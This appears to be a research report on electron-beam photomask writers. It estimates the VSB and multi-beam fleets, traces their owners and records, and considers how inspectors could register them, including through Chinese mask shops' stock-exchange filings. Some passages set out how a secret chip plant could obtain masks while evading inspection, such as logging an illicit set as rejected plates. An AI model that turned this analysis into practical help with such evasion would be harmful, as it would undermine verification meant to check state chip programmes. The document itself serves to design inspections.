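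Public data have become scarcer. For the year to June 2020, ten mask makers reported 558,834 masks, and the number written on multi-beam machines had more than doubled from the year before. That total is of little use for assessing the VSB fleet without the VSB share and writing time. In more recent surveys by the eBeam Initiative (2025), industry figures give their opinions; 88 percent of respondents in 2025 expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase over the next three years. NuFlare's own accounts stopped being a public source when Toshiba bought out the other shareholders. NuFlare Technology announced in *株式の併合並びに単元株式数の定めの廃止及び定款の一部変更に関するお知らせ* (2020) that it expected to leave the Tokyo stock exchange on 30 March 2020.

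Even when NuFlare was publicly listed, it did not disclose who had bought what. Because its contracts require confidentiality, its 2018 report identifies the largest customers only by letter when giving their shares of sales, and lists their names separately in alphabetical order. One customer accounted for 47 percent of sales that year, and three for 77 percent. The list of names covers two years and includes Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC, GlobalFoundries and the Advanced Mask Technology Center, a mask shop in Dresden. Inspectors could probably account for a large part of the fleet by visiting a few big companies. Checking the remaining machines would take most of the work, because they are scattered among smaller shops. These include Chinese shops, whose purchases appear in their own filings.

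### Old, resold and retired machines

NuFlare's first 100 machines are now at least about 14 years old. At the 2024 panel, Naoya Hayashi of the Japanese mask maker DNP said some VSB writers were reaching the end of their lives and both suppliers of multi-beam writers were preparing mid-range machines to replace them. Some of the work may go to advanced laser writers instead, though Hayashi said making the two kinds of machine compatible was complicated.

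These replacements matter to a register because nobody has to destroy the old writer. A chipmaker that buys a multi-beam machine could keep its EBM-8000 for coarser masks, strip it for parts, put it in storage or sell it to a smaller shop. A shipment total would count the old machine the same way in all four cases. The survey method, by contrast, covers only machines that write masks for companies willing to answer, so a working writer that had dropped out of commercial use would add nothing to the reported hours.

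NuFlare's and JEOL's delivery and service records would presumably fill part of this gap, as ASML's do for scanners, but they would not show a second-hand buyer who never asked for parts or repairs. Toshiba Machine's early deliveries and Hitachi's are harder to trace, because the files may have passed between companies or been thrown away.

An old writer could still be misused despite its slowness. By the formula above, an EBM-6000 would take 28 hours to write a mask that an EBM-9500 finishes in under six. A commercial shop with customers waiting could not work at that pace, but a secret plant that needed masks for only one design might be able to. Inspectors would therefore have reason to ask for each machine's sales history back to about 1999, and to assume that a writer may still work if its last known owner cannot show it to them.

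## Multi-beam writers from IMS Nanofabrication and NuFlare

Multi-beam writers are much newer than VSB machines. IMS built the first commercial one in 2014, and only IMS and NuFlare have since sold them in any number. Their best-known owners are large chipmakers and mask makers. These facts should make them easier to register than VSB machines, although there are probably more of them than is commonly thought.

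### How one beam becomes half a million

An electron source at the top of the machine produces a single beam. Lenses widen this beam and make its electrons travel in parallel. It then hits an aperture plate full of tiny square holes. The plate blocks most of the electrons and lets the rest through as separate narrow beams. The first commercial machines produced 262,144 of these narrow beams.

The blanking plate sits just below. It is a chip with a hole for each beam and a pair of electrodes at each hole. When the chip applies a voltage to a pair, the electric field bends that beam slightly, so the beam hits a barrier further down. The other beams continue to the mask. *Make a core engine ready to empower high quality multi-beam mask writer* (2024) describes a recent plate that fits 590,000 holes and electrode pairs into an area less than 15 millimetres across. The plate degrades with use,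 so owners have to keep buying new ones.

More lenses then shrink the array of beams 200-fold, so a hole 4 micrometres wide produces a beam 20 nanometres wide at the mask. A stage moves the mask underneath while electric fields steer the array, so the beams cover the mask in strips. Several beams expose each spot in turn, which evens out small differences between beams. The blanking plate can also leave a beam on for only part of the available time, giving spots at the edge of a shape a partial dose. This lets the machine position the edge more finely than the width of a beam.

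IMS and NuFlare use almost the same arrangement but accelerate the electrons at different points. NuFlare accelerates them to their full energy of 50,000 electronvolts before splitting the beam, because fast electrons are less sensitive to stray electric charge. IMS splits and switches the beams at 5,000 electronvolts and accelerates them afterwards, which protects the blanking plate's electronics from X-rays.

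### Why intricate patterns take no longer

A VSB writer goes only where the pattern needs exposing, but a multi-beam writer passes over the whole area regardless. In simplified form,

write time = A / (m × b²) × max(D / J, t)

where A is the area to be written, m is the number of beams and b is the width of each. The first part of the formula, A / (m × b²), is the number of steps the array needs to cover the mask. In each step the machine has to deliver the dose, which takes D / J as it does in a VSB writer, and load the next set of on-off instructions into the blanking plate, which takes t. It does both at once, so only the slower one counts. The number of shapes in the pattern doesn't appear anywhere.

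NuFlare's MBM-2000PLUS has about 250,000 beams, each 16 nanometres wide, and needs about 211 million steps to cover an area of 104 by 130 millimetres. With a resist that needs 150 microcoulombs per square centimetre, each step takes 47 microseconds, so the total is about 2.8 hours. This calculation leaves out dose corrections and the stage's turns at the end of each strip, among other things. NuFlare's own figure is 8.7 hours.

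With the same resist, NuFlare's EBM-9500 would take about 15 hours to write a mask with 300 billion flashes and 49 hours to write one with a trillion, according to the VSB formula. The multi-beam machine would take 8.7 hours for either.

That resist needs over seven times the dose assumed earlier for VSB writers, which is one reason multi-beam machines are better suited to EUV masks. Electrons land at random, so if each spot receives only a few, the number varies noticeably between neighbouring spots and the edges of lines come out rough. Mask makers therefore prefer less sensitive resists for their finest masks, since these need more electrons and the randomness averages out. In *Requirements and strategies of High-NA EUV mask using MBMW*, Cho, Noh and colleagues (2024) credit the multi-beam writer's constant write time and fine resolution with opening the way to EUV.

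Multi-beam writing also helps with curved patterns. In a method called inverse lithography, software starts from the pattern wanted on the wafer and works backwards to the mask that would print it best. That mask is usually full of curves, which slow a VSB writer down. A multi-beam writer writes curves as quickly as straight lines, though the data files can become enormous. NuFlare developed a format that describes curves directly instead of as many rectangles, which cut the data for one such pattern by 90 percent. In a 2025 industry survey, 77 percent of respondents expected leading mask shops to be able to make at least a limited number of curved masks in volume by the end of 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*.

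### The models and their speeds

IMS built a proof of concept in 2010 and then formed a consortium with Intel, TSMC, DNP and Photronics, according to its company history. It completed the first commercial machine, the Alpha tool, in February 2014 and delivered two Beta tools to consortium members. In 2016 it made data flow to the beams ten times faster, resulting in its first production model, the MBMW-101. Klein and Platzgummer (2016) reported in *MBMW-101* that the upgraded machines could write a full mask for the 7-nanometre generation in less than 10 hours.

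IMS followed with the MBMW-201, for 5-nanometre chips, in 2019 and the MBMW-261 in 2022. In 2023 it introduced the MBMW-301 for 2-nanometre chips. This model has close to 600,000 beams and twice the current density of the MBMW-201. Semiconductor Engineering reported that IMS planned to release the MBMW-301's successor, the MBMW-401, in 2025.

NuFlare designed its first commercial model, the MBM-1000, for 5-nanometre chips. Its later machines have a much higher current density than IMS's MBMW-101, which helps them expose insensitive resists. The write times below are the manufacturers' own figures.

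| Model | Introduced | Beams | Beam width | Current density (A/cm²) | Write time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS MBMW-101 | 2016 | 262,000 | 20 nm | up to 1 | under 10 hours |
| NuFlare MBM-2000 | 2021 | 250,000 | 16 nm | 2.5 | 9.5 hours at 150 µC/cm² |
| NuFlare MBM-2000PLUS | 2022 | 250,000 | 16 nm | 3.2 | 8.7 hours at 150 µC/cm² |
| NuFlare MBM-3000 | 2023 | 500,000 | 12 nm | 3.6 | 10.5 hours at 200 µC/cm² |

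Write times have barely improved because the makers have used the extra beams and current to draw finer detail at higher doses. NuFlare's MBM-4000, on sale since 2025, also has 500,000 beams. It places patterns to within 1.1 nanometres and controls their size to within 0.5 nanometres, according to PR Times' *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026).

These write times are probably optimistic for everyday production. In 2023, Samsung's speaker gave a write time of 14 to 18 hours for an EUV mask, well above any of them, perhaps because Samsung used a different resist or an older machine.

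Both companies have also started to sell multi-beam writers for less advanced masks. IMS released the MBMW-100 Flex in 2023 for chips from the 32- to the 10-nanometre generation, and NuFlare has presented an MBM-2000C for older chips. These models still matter to an inspector because a plant without EUV scanners could use a fast writer for its immersion masks, and smaller independent shops are more likely to buy a Flex than an MBMW-301.

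### Known owners

IMS doesn't publish a customer list. Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as manufacturers for which the speed of IMS's machines is critical, but they don't say that each of them owns one. There is other evidence for some of them. For example, Intel's mask shop has run tests on its own MBMW-201, and the head of operations at Micron's mask shop has described multi-beam writing as standard for EUV masks. Among the independent mask makers, DNP has used an IMS machine since 2017.

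The best-documented installation is an MBMW-100 Flex in Dresden. In November 2024, Tekscend Photomask (2024) announced that it and the Advanced Mask Technology Center had installed the machine, which they called the first multi-beam mask writer in Europe. Tekscend said the machine cut the writing time for complex masks from several days to between 7 and 12 hours. IMS quotes 3 to 5 hours for the model, so the Dresden shop may be using slower settings or more demanding resists.

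If the Dresden machine was the first in Europe, IMS sold all its earlier multi-beam writers to customers outside Europe. Each of those exports should have generated customs records, which an inspector could compare with IMS's delivery records.

### Estimating the fleet

The most recent public count, from June 2023, is 50 multi-beam tools in the field. It comes from Semiconductor Engineering's report of a talk that Mathias Tomandl of IMS gave on the company's plans at a conference in Dresden. The count seems to cover only IMS's machines. IMS had counted more than 30 when it was preparing to introduce the models it released in 2022 and 2023.

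The number delivered since then has to be estimated from the earlier rate. IMS delivered 50 machines in the seven years from 2016, or about seven a year. The rise from just over 30 to 50 suggests that it was delivering faster by the end of that period, perhaps 15 a year. At 7 to 15 a year, it would have delivered another 25 to 50 machines by the end of 2026, for a total of about 75 to 100.

JEOL supplies part of every IMS machine, so its accounts offer a rough check. Stock Analysis' *JEOL Ltd. (FRA:JEL)* (2026) gives its industrial-equipment division's revenue as ¥39.0 billion in the year to March 2024 and ¥56.5 billion the year after. Envalith gives ¥48.1 billion for the year to March 2026. The three years total about ¥144 billion, but the division also sells single-beam writers, 3D printers and other equipment. If JEOL received ¥3 billion for each multi-beam machine, and these made up between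 half and all of the revenue, it supplied parts for 24 to 48 machines.

This fits the first estimate, but the ¥3 billion is a guess, and if JEOL earned half as much per machine, the revenue would cover twice as many. The accounts are better evidence about the trend. Envalith attributes a 14.8 percent fall in the division's revenue in the latest year to a delayed recovery in demand for multi-beam systems. JEOL expected the following year to be flat, according to Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. IMS is therefore unlikely to have delivered far more than 15 machines a year recently.

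NuFlare's multi-beam machines are harder to count because the company has published no accounts since Toshiba took it private. In its best year before that, it had mask-writer sales of ¥52.5 billion. We can estimate its deliveries by assuming that sales have stayed at that level, that a fifth comes from parts and service, and that a multi-beam writer costs ¥5–7 billion. If multi-beam machines account for between half and all of the remaining sales, NuFlare has delivered three to eight a year, or about 15 to 45 since it launched the MBM-2000 in May 2021.

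These estimates give roughly 90 to 145 multi-beam writers worldwide, though the true number could lie outside that range because several of the assumptions are guesses. Still, the fleet is probably at least half the size of the VSB fleet, which was about 200 machines in 2019. Inspectors could not assume that there are few enough multi-beam writers to make registering them easy.

### Who holds the records

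IMS is based in Brunn am Gebirge, near Vienna, but the American chipmaker Intel controls it. Intel first invested in IMS in 2009 and announced plans in 2016 to buy the company (LaPedus, 2016, *Deploying Multi-Beam Mask Writers*). It later sold nearly 20 percent to the investment firm Bain Capital, then agreed to sell about 10 percent to TSMC in a deal that valued IMS at about $4.3 billion (Intel, 2023). Intel kept a majority and said that IMS would remain a standalone subsidiary.

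This ownership could help or hinder inspectors. The US and Austrian governments would both have some influence over the company, so either could press it to open its records. But Intel and TSMC make chips themselves and would have their own writers to declare. An inspectorate that relied on IMS's delivery list would therefore depend on a company partly owned by the firms it was inspecting.

Inspectors could check that list against JEOL's production records in Japan, because JEOL builds part of each machine. Under a long-term agreement, IMS makes the part that produces and controls the beams. JEOL makes the platform, including a stage that glides on a cushion of air inside the vacuum chamber, according to IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL Partner to Provide World’s First Production Multi-Beam Mask Writer*. The MBMW-301 also has a JEOL stage. The records should therefore show one platform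 for every IMS writer, and a platform without a matching writer would need explaining. Inspectors would have to avoid counting the same machine twice, since Asia Electronics Industry's *Multi-Beam Mask Writer Cuts Tact Time of IC Process*, for instance, describes the MBMW series as JEOL's own product.

NuFlare has no such partner. SEMI's *NuFlare Technology, Inc* lists its head office in Yokohama, and the company stations service engineers near its customers. A June 2026 job advertisement on CareerCross (2026) offered postings in Shanghai or four Taiwanese cities (Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung), with possible later moves to North America or Germany. The engineers inspect machines, recommend when to replace worn parts and write reports on each machine's condition. These reports would show an inspector where a writer was and whether it still worked.

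### Mainland China

Public evidence does not show whether there is a multi-beam writer in mainland China. The companies that IMS and its customers have named are based in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Germany, but they are only some of the owners, and a company may keep a machine outside its home country. NuFlare's Shanghai posting suggests that the company maintains mask writers in China, but these could all be VSB machines.

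Chinese mask shops have less reason than others to buy a multi-beam writer. ASML counts no EUV scanners in China, so a Chinese shop would have few customers for EUV masks. But it could use the machine for the most intricate immersion masks, which models such as the Flex are aimed at. The quickest way to find out whether Chinese shops have bought any would be to ask IMS, JEOL and NuFlare for their export records and compare them with the shops' own purchase records.

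### Compared with VSB writers

Multi-beam writers would be considerably easier to register than VSB machines, mainly because they are newer. The companies that built them are still in business and still service them. An inspector would not have to trace machines from the 1980s and 1990s through Toshiba Machine's files, or find out what became of Hitachi's. Owners also have a regular reason to contact the makers, because they need replacement blanking plates, whereas the owner of an old VSB writer might keep it running with parts from another machine.

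If the makers cooperate, a nearly complete list of serial numbers and first owners could probably be compiled within months. Keeping it accurate will become harder as the machines age. The oldest MBMW-101s are now about ten years old, and their owners may soon sell them to smaller shops, as VSB owners have been able to do for decades. The newer models for less advanced masks will also add owners. A register started now could record resales as they happen.

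An agreement that started with multi-beam machines because they were easy to list would cover nearly all EUV masks, but it would leave out VSB writers, which could still make masks for a plant without EUV scanners.

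## What one unregistered writer could produce

A register with a few gaps would still be useful if each unregistered writer could make only a few masks. To test this, suppose a government secretly builds a plant that makes AI chips at about 7 nanometres using only DUV scanners. SMIC already makes such chips this way, and its process reached volume production in 2023, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023).

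### How many masks the plant needs

In the year to June 2017, ten mask makers reported an average of 76 masks per set for chips from 7 up to 11 nanometres, and 65 for the next coarser group, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. The leading chipmakers were still developing EUV then, so 76 should be close to the number for a plant without it.

The true figure for 7 nanometres may be higher, because the average also covers 10-nanometre chips. Applied Materials (2018), an American equipment maker, put the most advanced sets at 80 to 100 masks. McLellan (2020) estimates in *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5* that TSMC's 5-nanometre process needs about 75 masks with EUV and would have needed more than 100 without it.

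It is less clear how many of the 76 masks need an electron beam. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from Tom's Hardware, says that a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, against nine with EUV. Since a full set has about 76 masks, these steps presumably cover only the finest layers, and 34 is a reasonable minimum. A mask shop could write many of the other masks with lasers. The calculation below assumes that 70 masks need an electron beam, which is probably too many, so it probably understates the writer's output.

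### One writer's output in a year

Nanjing Guanshi Technology (2026), in *审核问询函的回复*, its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, calls the mask writer the bottleneck of a mask shop. Guanshi is building a shop in Ningbo and calculates its capacity from its writers alone. The same method gives

sets per year = 8,760 × u × y / (n × h)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the share of them the machine spends writing, y is the share of masks that turn out usable, n is the number of electron-beam masks in a set and h is the hours each takes to write.

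Suppose first that every mask is usable and takes 12 hours. A set of 70 then takes 840 hours to write, or 50 days on a machine that writes 70 percent of the time, so one writer makes about seven sets a year. The 12 hours is an average, and would be about right if 20 difficult masks took 24 hours each and the other 50 took 7. Platzgummer, in *Advances in Multi-Beam Mask Writing*, reports write times of more than a day for masks below 10 nanometres on a VSB writer, so some of the difficult masks might take longer. Even if every mask took 30 hours, a set would take 125 days and the writer would make nearly three a year.

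Mask makers reported that nearly 94 percent of their masks were usable in the year to June 2018 (eBeam Initiative, 2018). At that rate, the main estimate falls to 6.9 sets. Most of the masks in that average are simple, though, and an inexperienced shop making difficult ones would do worse. As a pessimistic comparison, 64.3 percent of the first EUV masks were usable in the 2017 survey. The table changes one assumption at a time.

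| Assumption changed | Sets per year |
|---|---|
| None (70 masks, 12 hours each, 70% use, 94% usable) | 6.9 |
| 8.64 hours per mask, the 2019 survey average for VSB writers | 9.5 |
| 30 hours per mask | 2.7 |
| 34 electron-beam masks per set | 14.1 |
| 100 electron-beam masks per set | 4.8 |
| 90% use | 8.8 |
| 50% use | 4.9 |
| 65% usable | 4.7 |

Writing time affects output the most. It depends on the machine's age and the intricacy of the patterns, so an inspector who finds a writer missing should first ask which model it is. None of these changes alone brings output below two sets a year. If all four unfavourable assumptions held at once (100 masks per set, 30 hours per mask, the machine in use 50 percent of the time and 65 percent of masks usable), the writer would still finish a set in about 55 weeks.

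In the 2017 survey, a mask for 10- or 7-nanometre chips took almost 12 days on average from order to delivery, and writing was only part of that time. Because a shop can inspect one mask while it writes the next, the other steps would add perhaps two weeks to the time needed for the whole set.

After the first set, a plant that never changed its design would need only replacement masks, and even replacing all 70 once a year would take about a seventh of the writer's time. If the first design turned out to be faulty, the plant would need new masks only for the layers that changed. One old VSB writer could therefore supply a secret plant and still be idle for months.

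### Compared with the scanners

Suppose the plant processes 10,000 wafers a month and exposes each wafer once with each of its 76 masks, making 760,000 exposures a month. Tom's Hardware lists ASML's NXT:2100i immersion scanner at 295 wafers an hour. Running at that speed 70 percent of the time, a scanner makes about 5,000 exposures a day, or 150,000 a month, so the plant needs about five scanners. The best machines in commercial use have run faster, at more than 6,000 wafers a day, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. If only the 34 finest steps required immersion, three immersion scanners would be enough, with cheaper scanners for the rest. A plant with older machines, or one that had to repeat many exposures, might need ten.

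The plant would need twice as many scanners to double its output, but it could use the same masks. Each mask would be in a scanner for only about 34 hours a month at 10,000 wafers, and 68 hours at 20,000. A secret programme would therefore have to hide more scanners as its output grew, but one mask writer would be enough for a small plant or a large one.

A missing scanner would still matter, because by the same arithmetic it could print about 2,000 wafers a month. If each wafer held 60 large AI chips and a fifth of them worked, that would be 24,000 chips a month. A writer with no scanners to use its masks would produce no chips. If inspectors found four of the five scanners in a 10,000-wafer plant, they would cut its output by 80 percent, while finding four of five hidden writers might not reduce it at all.

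A writer also needs to stay hidden for less time than the scanners, because it finishes its work in about two months. Scanners must run for as long as the plant makes chips, which gives inspectors and intelligence agencies years to find them. *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Jones, 2018) estimates that each exposure adds about a day and a half to a wafer's time in the plant, so a wafer with 76 exposures would take almost four months. The writer could therefore finish its work and be dismantled before the plant completed its first wafer.

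The register would therefore have to be almost complete, and up to date. There are probably about 300 electron-beam mask writers in the world, counting both VSB and multi-beam machines, so a register that covered 99 percent of them would miss three, any of which might be able to supply the plant. The 90-day updates that Scher and colleagues propose for AI chips would also be too slow for mask writers, because an owner could write a full set of masks between updates.

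### Masks from a declared writer

Even a complete register would not stop a declared mask shop from making masks for an undeclared plant. A standard six-inch quartz mask plate weighs about a third of a kilogram, so a whole set of masks would weigh about 25 kilograms without cases.

The extra work would be hard to notice in a busy shop. A mask set takes about 15 percent of one writer's working time for a year, or 1.5 percent of the total for a shop with ten writers. At 12 hours a mask, that shop would write about 5,100 plates a year and reject about 300. The illicit set would add 74 plates, including its own rejects, and the shop could record them all as rejected.

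Inspectors could ask to see the rejected plates, most of which should have a fault they could check. *Analyzing EUV Mask Costs* (Lercel and Kasprowicz, 2017) analyses an industry survey in which about 59 percent of losses came from pattern defects, 7 percent from wrong line widths and 5 percent from misplaced patterns. A shop that destroyed its rejects before inspection would remove this evidence.

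A secret plant would also have a practical reason to prefer an established shop. Guanshi says a chip plant usually takes six to nine months to approve a new mask supplier, because it has to test samples, wait for the supplier to correct any problems, and then print trial wafers. A shop that already made masks for the same manufacturing process would have solved most of those problems.

If the secret plant made the same chip as a declared one, the shop could make another copy of an existing mask set. An inspector who examined the patterns would find nothing unfamiliar. Only the number of copies would be suspicious, and chipmakers legitimately order spares and replacements, so inspectors would have to track where the finished masks went.

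### What else a mask shop needs

An unregistered writer can't produce a usable mask by itself. Guanshi's mask shop, which is meant for chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older, had received 31 imported machines by the end of 2025, and only three of them were writers.

| Type of machine | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mask writers | 3 | Expose the pattern |
| Process machines | 5 | Bake, develop and etch the plate, and strip the resist |
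| Measuring machines | 6 | Check the widths and positions of lines |
| Defect inspection machines | 6 | Look for faults in the pattern |
| Imaging simulators | 2 | Predict how the mask will print |
| Repair machines | 2 | Correct faults |
| Other machines | 7 | Clean the plate and attach the pellicle |

Guanshi's full plan budgets 760 million yuan for measuring and inspection machines and 590 million for writers and process machines combined. A few foreign companies make most of this equipment, and deliveries took 18 to 48 months. A shop making masks for 7-nanometre chips would need more sensitive inspection machines than Guanshi's.

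Skipping mask inspection would be risky. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* notes that one mask exposes many thousands of wafers and that any defect on it is transferred to every chip. A plant could instead print test wafers and look for faults that recur in the same place, but this would be slow, and the plant would still need a way to repair the mask.

The shop also needs experienced staff. Guanshi's shop had 125 employees at the end of 2025. One of its managers had more than 35 years' experience, including at TSMC and SMIC, and had helped build five mask shops. Few people have that background, and intelligence agencies might notice if several of them disappeared into an unexplained project.

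Materials would be easier to hide. Guanshi buys its blanks and pellicles from Japanese and South Korean suppliers, which could in principle report their sales. But a 76-mask set would need only about 81 blanks if 94 percent of the masks were usable, and a mask shop could easily set that many aside from its ordinary orders.

These requirements make it much harder to build a secret mask shop from nothing, and inspectors can also look for the other machines it would need, particularly those for defect inspection. The requirements are less of an obstacle to a government that already has a mask shop, because it could put an unregistered writer there and use the existing equipment and staff. It could also divide the work between two sites. Guanshi sold some early customers partly processed masks before all its own equipment was in place, and a hidden shop could likewise write and etch its plates,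 then send them to a declared shop for inspection and repair.

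## Electron-beam writers in Chinese mask shops, as company filings show them

China already has mask shops that could use an unregistered writer, and some of them publish a surprising amount about their machines. Several are listed in Shanghai, and when a listed company wants to sell new shares, the Shanghai Stock Exchange can send it written questions about what the money is for. The company's replies are public, so an inspector who cannot see the writer manufacturers' delivery records could reasonably start with these answers.

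### Guanshi's three writers

The most detailed answers come from Guanshi, which cut polarising film and made other display parts before it started its mask shop in Ningbo. In January 2026 the exchange asked Guanshi to justify raising up to 700 million yuan (about $100 million), most of it for that shop. Guanshi's reply two months later includes a dated history of the plant.

Guanshi began ordering imported machines in early 2023 and broke ground that October. Its first electron-beam writer arrived in July 2024, and customers received their first sample masks in October. In March 2025 Guanshi delivered a mask for 55-nanometre chips for testing and got its 40-nanometre line working. A writer for 28-nanometre masks followed in December 2025.

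Guanshi calls a line working once all its machines run together and give repeatable results, even if the shop hasn't sold the masks that line can make. By the end of February 2026 it had sold masks worth 21.9 million yuan in total, of which only 0.83 million came from masks for 65-nanometre chips or finer. It had sold none for 55- or 40-nanometre chips. An inspector who judged the shop by its sales would think it supplied makers of older chips and would underestimate its machines.

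Guanshi had three writers at the end of 2025 but counts laser and electron-beam machines together. Its product list includes laser-written masks, so it presumably has at least one laser writer. Those masks go no finer than the 130-nanometre generation, so the 28-nanometre writer almost certainly uses an electron beam. Guanshi therefore probably has one laser writer and two electron-beam writers.

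The reply names neither the makers nor the models, but Guanshi says that the key machines for mask making come mainly from the United States, Japan, Germany, Sweden and other countries. Since it does not list Austria, NuFlare or JEOL probably built the electron-beam writers, and Sweden would fit a laser writer from Mycronic. This is only a guess, because "other countries" could include Austria. Even if NuFlare is the maker, an inspector would need the model, because a "28 nm writer" could, for example, be either version of the EBM-8000P.

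The shop's equipment costs also suggest a price for the 28-nanometre writer. Its 31 imported machines cost 1.2 billion yuan. At the end of 2025, Guanshi had not yet accepted three of them, which cost 389 million yuan in total, an average of about 130 million each. The other 28 averaged 29 million. The 28-nanometre writer had only just arrived, so it was probably one of the three. At the exchange rate of the time, 130 million yuan was a little under 3 billion yen, close to the lowest price assumed earlier for a VSB writer.

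The sales figures also allow a rough estimate of how busy the first electron-beam writer was. Guanshi earned about 7 million yuan from ordinary chrome masks written with electrons, at an average price of about 18,600 yuan, so it sold around 380 of them. Writing them would have taken about 3,300 hours at 8.64 hours each, the average for VSB writers in the 2019 industry survey. Roughly 12,400 hours passed between the start of trial production and the end of February 2026. The writer was therefore in use for these masks perhaps a quarter of the time, or somewhat more if Guanshi sold many of its early, partly processed plates at a lower price.

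Some of the remaining time must have gone to samples and tests, but a new shop waiting for customers' approval has many idle hours. It could write an illicit mask set in those hours without delaying any commercial order.

Guanshi does not identify its buyers either. One customer, listed only by number, bought 88 percent of the masks. Guanshi also signed a cooperation agreement in 2023 with a company it describes only as a leading Chinese chipmaker. An inspector could learn from the reply where the writers are, but not whose chips the masks are for.

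Guanshi plans to have five writers in total, able to make 13,500 plates a year, so it still has two to buy. It intends to spend some of the new money on back-up machines at critical steps, because customers expect deliveries to continue when a machine breaks down. This gives a shop a sound commercial reason to own a writer it seldom uses, which would make spare capacity harder for inspectors to question.

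### What can be learned about other shops

No other Chinese mask maker's filings are as detailed, but a shop's products are some evidence of its equipment. Guanshi uses electron beams to write its chrome masks at 110 nanometres and below. If other shops do the same, one that delivers 90-nanometre masks probably has at least one electron-beam writer.

| Firm | Place | Writers | Date | Most advanced masks | Source |
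|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanshi | Ningbo | 3, probably 2 of them electron-beam | July 2024 and December 2025 (electron-beam) | 65 nm in production, 55 nm in testing, 40 nm line working | Guanshi |
| Longtu | Zhuhai and Shenzhen | Electron-beam writing in use | By July 2026 | 90 nm in production, 65 nm samples | Guotai Haitong |
| Qingyi | Shenzhen | 4 budgeted for a new plant | 2024 | 180 nm in production, 65 nm planned | Pan-China, Guanshi |
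| Luwei | Shenzhen | Electron-beam likely | – | 130 nm in small batches, 90 nm samples | Guanshi |
| Disi Microelectronics | Wuxi | Electron-beam likely | 40 nm line opened July 2024 | 90 nm, with 55 and 40 nm in development | Guanshi |
| Zhongwei Mask | Wuxi | Unknown | – | 130 nm, working towards 40 nm | Guanshi |
| Anhui Jingmei | Anhui | Unknown | Construction began October 2025 | Described only as "high-end" | Guanshi |

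Guotai Haitong Securities (2026), the bank sponsoring Longtu's latest share sale, reports in *上市保荐书* that Longtu's electron-beam technology is in mature use. It also describes a planned 1.95-billion-yuan line in Zhuhai that would make 15,000 masks a year for 40- to 28-nanometre chips. Guanshi expects to need five writers for a slightly smaller output of similar masks, so Longtu might need about six.

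Counting a mask shop's writers can overstate how many electron-beam machines it has, because some may be laser writers. In *审核问询函中有关财务事项的说明*, Qingyi's auditor, Pan-China Certified Public Accountants (2024), lists four writers for a new plant that would make masks for 250- to 65-nanometre chips. Their combined budget is 153.6 million yuan, or about 38 million each, and the total would buy about one new VSB writer. The plant is meant to produce 25,120 masks a year. Even if all four machines ran without a break, they could spend an average of only 1.4 hours on each mask, which is much faster than VSB writers usually work. Most of the four are therefore probably lasers, perhaps alongside one cheap or second-hand electron-beam machine for the finest masks.

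The same document budgets 304 million yuan for five more writers at another plant, but that plant makes masks for display screens. Chinese companies call all of these machines 光刻机, which is also the usual word for a scanner. Someone who counted machines by searching Chinese filings for that word would therefore count display writers, laser writers and scanners together.

The rows for Luwei, Disi, Zhongwei and Jingmei are based on what Guanshi has written about its competitors, and Guanshi had a reason to make itself look advanced beside them. It was also careless, giving Qingyi's best volume product as 180 nanometres in one table and 250 in another, and leaving New Ray Mask, another maker of chip masks, off its list of Chinese competitors. An inspector could use these entries to decide which shops to visit, but they are not reliable enough to fill in a register.

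Jingmei may matter most in the long run. The chipmaker Nexchip owns part of it, and Jingmei's planned investment is 12 billion yuan, about six times that of Guanshi's project. If Jingmei spent the same share on writers as Guanshi, at the same prices, it would buy about 30. The real number will probably be lower, since more advanced writers cost more and such totals often cover several phases of building. Writers take a long time to deliver, so suppliers' order books should show well in advance how many Jingmei will get.

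The filings indicate about five electron-beam writers in China: two at Guanshi and at least one each at Longtu, Luwei and Disi. They give delivery dates only for Guanshi's machines and list no serial numbers, so an inspector would have to get those from the manufacturers or the shops.

### Dependence on foreign machines

Longtu, like Guanshi, buys its writers and other main machines mostly from abroad, and pays for foreign purchases in dollars, yen and euros. Makers in Japan, Taiwan and a few other places dominate the supply of the quartz blanks and pellicles it uses, and its five largest suppliers accounted for 72 percent of its spending on materials.

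In July 2026 Guotai Haitong warned investors that China's relations with the United States and Japan were complicated and changeable. The bank wrote that trade restrictions mainly affected advanced chipmaking, but that those countries might extend them to the equipment and materials Longtu already used. It said this could raise costs, lengthen delivery times or cut off supply completely. Guanshi, by contrast, had told the exchange in March 2026 that it had no unsolved equipment problems.

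The bank and Guanshi were answering different questions. A bank has to list everything that could go wrong, whereas the exchange had asked Guanshi whether its project faced major uncertainty, and Guanshi wanted approval. Guanshi could also point out that all the imported machines it had ordered so far had arrived. Longtu still has to buy the machines for its 40- to 28-nanometre line, so a new restriction would hurt it more. Longtu is asking investors for 1.46 billion yuan to build the line, which suggests that its managers expect to be able to buy the machines.

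This dependence helps a register only while trade continues. If governments stopped the sales, Chinese shops would have more reason to buy old writers from each other or try Chinese-made ones, and foreign manufacturers' delivery records would not show these purchases.

### In-house shops

None of the mask makers in the table was selling masks for 7-nanometre chips, though SMIC has sold such chips since 2022. Guanshi says that leading chipmakers, including SMIC, make most of their masks for processes finer than 28 nanometres in their own mask departments, and that this work is highly secret. SMIC has begun to buy masks for older chips from independent shops. The most important masks for a secret AI chip plant are therefore the ones it is most likely to make in-house.

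SMIC is also a listed company, but its mask shop is a department that does not have to raise money separately, so no stock exchange asks how many writers the shop has or when the next one will arrive. Guanshi disclosed its three writers because it was short of cash and needed shareholders to pay for the rest of its project. Its debts had risen from 39 to 65 percent of its assets in less than two years. A chipmaker with ample funds, or a mask shop funded directly by the state, would have no such reason to disclose its writers.

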